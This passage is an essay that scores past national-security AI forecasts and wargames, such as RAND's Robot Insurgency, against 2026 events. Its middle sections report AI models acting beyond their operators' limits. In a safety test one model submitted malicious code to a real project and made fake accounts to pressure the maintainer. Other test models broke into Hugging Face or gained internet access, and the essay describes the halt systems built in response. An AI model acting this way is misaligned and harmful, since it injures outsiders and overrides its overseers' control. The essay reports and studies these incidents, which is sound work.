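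Global Trends 2040, published by the US National Intelligence Council in March 2021, includes a scenario called "Separate Silos", in which the world splits into economic and security blocs with their own supply chains and internets. In another, "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China restore a strong trading relationship while competing for influence and technology. Since 2022 the trade in advanced chips has looked more like "Separate Silos", so the report covered that split in general terms. However, none of the three questions used to build its scenarios concerns the speed of AI progress. The report, which came out about 20 months before ChatGPT, treated AGI as a future possibility.

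The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, also published its *Final Report* in spring 2021. The commission recommended that the United States stay two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the machines that make them. Washington restricted exports of chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on the machines in 2023.

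This was a recommendation, so its success shows influence or good political judgement more than forecasting ability. The commission had less success with its goal of making the Pentagon "AI-ready by 2025", judging by the unfilled posts in its responsible AI office.

The commission also warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends didn't change. This forecast is almost impossible to score, because if China hasn't overtaken the United States by 2031, the commission's supporters can say that Washington heeded the warning. A panelist in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study raised the same problem, objecting that some forecasts could cause or prevent the outcomes they predict.

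### What they saw and what they missed

The later studies were most accurate about institutions. Allen and Chan saw that the government would need to deal with commercial AI developers, and recommended more money for In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm, to work with them. The national security commission saw that Washington could use the supply of chips against China. The evidence for both points was already available. Companies were hiring many of the best researchers by 2017, and only a few firms in the world could make the most advanced chips.

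General-purpose language models were much harder to foresee. RAND's 1964 panel came closer in one respect than Allen and Chan, because it described a machine that could answer printed questions in English on many subjects, which is more like ChatGPT than a program that scans satellite photographs. But knowing in 1964 that such a machine would eventually exist would not have helped anyone plan for 1990. By 2017, many researchers had spent their careers on programs that each did one job, and a forecast based on those programs would naturally describe more of them.

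Earlier forecasts misjudged AI's speed in both directions. RAND's panel expected intelligent machines decades too early, while the intelligence council did not treat AI's speed as a central uncertainty in its scenarios, shortly before progress became very fast. It is safer for officials to plan for more than one speed, and to update those plans when tests show what new models can do, than to shift every forecast by a fixed number of years.

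Allen and Chan also recommended that the Pentagon run wargames about AI. Nine years later, in 2026, Harrigan was still proposing an amendment to require exercises about AGI, which suggests that the earlier recommendation, though sound, had little effect.

### The crisis games after their dates

RAND set *Robot Insurgency* in late 2025 and early 2026, somewhat closer to the present than most of its AGI games. No attack like the one in the script occurred in those months or has occurred since. But some AI systems acted outside the limits their operators had set, and a few of them affected real people or companies.

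In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a safety test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute's staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

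The same month, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. In September one of its research models gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

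RAND deserves some credit for having officials discuss AI agents that attack computer systems on their own at a time when many people would have called this science fiction. Its players also wanted a quick way to shut such agents down, and OpenAI has since built one for its own computers.

In other ways, the game prepared players for a different problem from the one in the real incidents. Players spent much of the first turn trying to work out who had attacked, whereas in the British case the institute was running the test and could examine what the model had done. The game also opens with a deadly attack, but the real incidents began when a few engineers noticed something wrong in a test. The decision to pause was OpenAI's and didn't require a Principals Committee meeting.

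The useful questions in 2026 were therefore about the stage before the game starts: who has to be told when a model attacks an outsider during a test, how soon they must be told, and whether a company can restart training on its own authority. *Robot Insurgency* could raise these questions with an earlier turn in which players hear about a contained incident at one laboratory and decide whether to act. Most groups would probably find that harder than responding to a massacre, because doing nothing would look reasonable.

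A year without such an attack is only weak evidence that the larger crisis was unrealistic. Suppose one analyst had put the chance of an attack at 20 percent a year and another at 1 percent. The first would have given an 80 percent chance of a year without one, and the second 99 percent. After such a year, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should lean towards the second, but only by about 55 to 45.

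No known AI-designed virus has caused a pandemic, as one does in *Viral Uplift*, and there is no public sign of a $200 billion Chinese crash programme like the one in *Two Moonshots*. But that imagined programme still led players to the right question, which was how Washington should deal with AI companies.

### Hindsight and the choice of examples

Six studies are too few to show whether national-security forecasters are good at their job, and these six may not be typical because they are ones people still remember. Kahn and Wiener's book survived because it was famous, and RAND's survey partly because it introduced many people to Delphi. Duller reports may have been more accurate but forgotten. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took a better approach to measuring accuracy. It set out to check at least 400 old forecasts and compare methods, subjects and time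 frames.

Scenarios are harder to treat this way because someone has to decide whether a story resembles what happened, and a think tank that runs enough games will eventually have one that seems to match. Anyone who knows about the Hugging Face break-in will notice the rogue agents in *Robot Insurgency* and may overlook the captured factories. If 2026 had gone differently, the same reader might have praised *Viral Uplift* instead.

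RAND could reduce this problem with little extra work. Before each new game, its staff could list a few events that would count as the scenario coming partly true, set a deadline for each, and ask the players to estimate how likely each one is. For a game about rogue agents, one such event might be an AI system breaking into an outside company's computers within 18 months. RAND could publish the list with the after-action report and have people who hadn't worked on the game check it after the deadlines passed. The players' estimates would also give the next group of officials a rough idea of how much to worry about each scenario, which RAND's eight futures don't provide.
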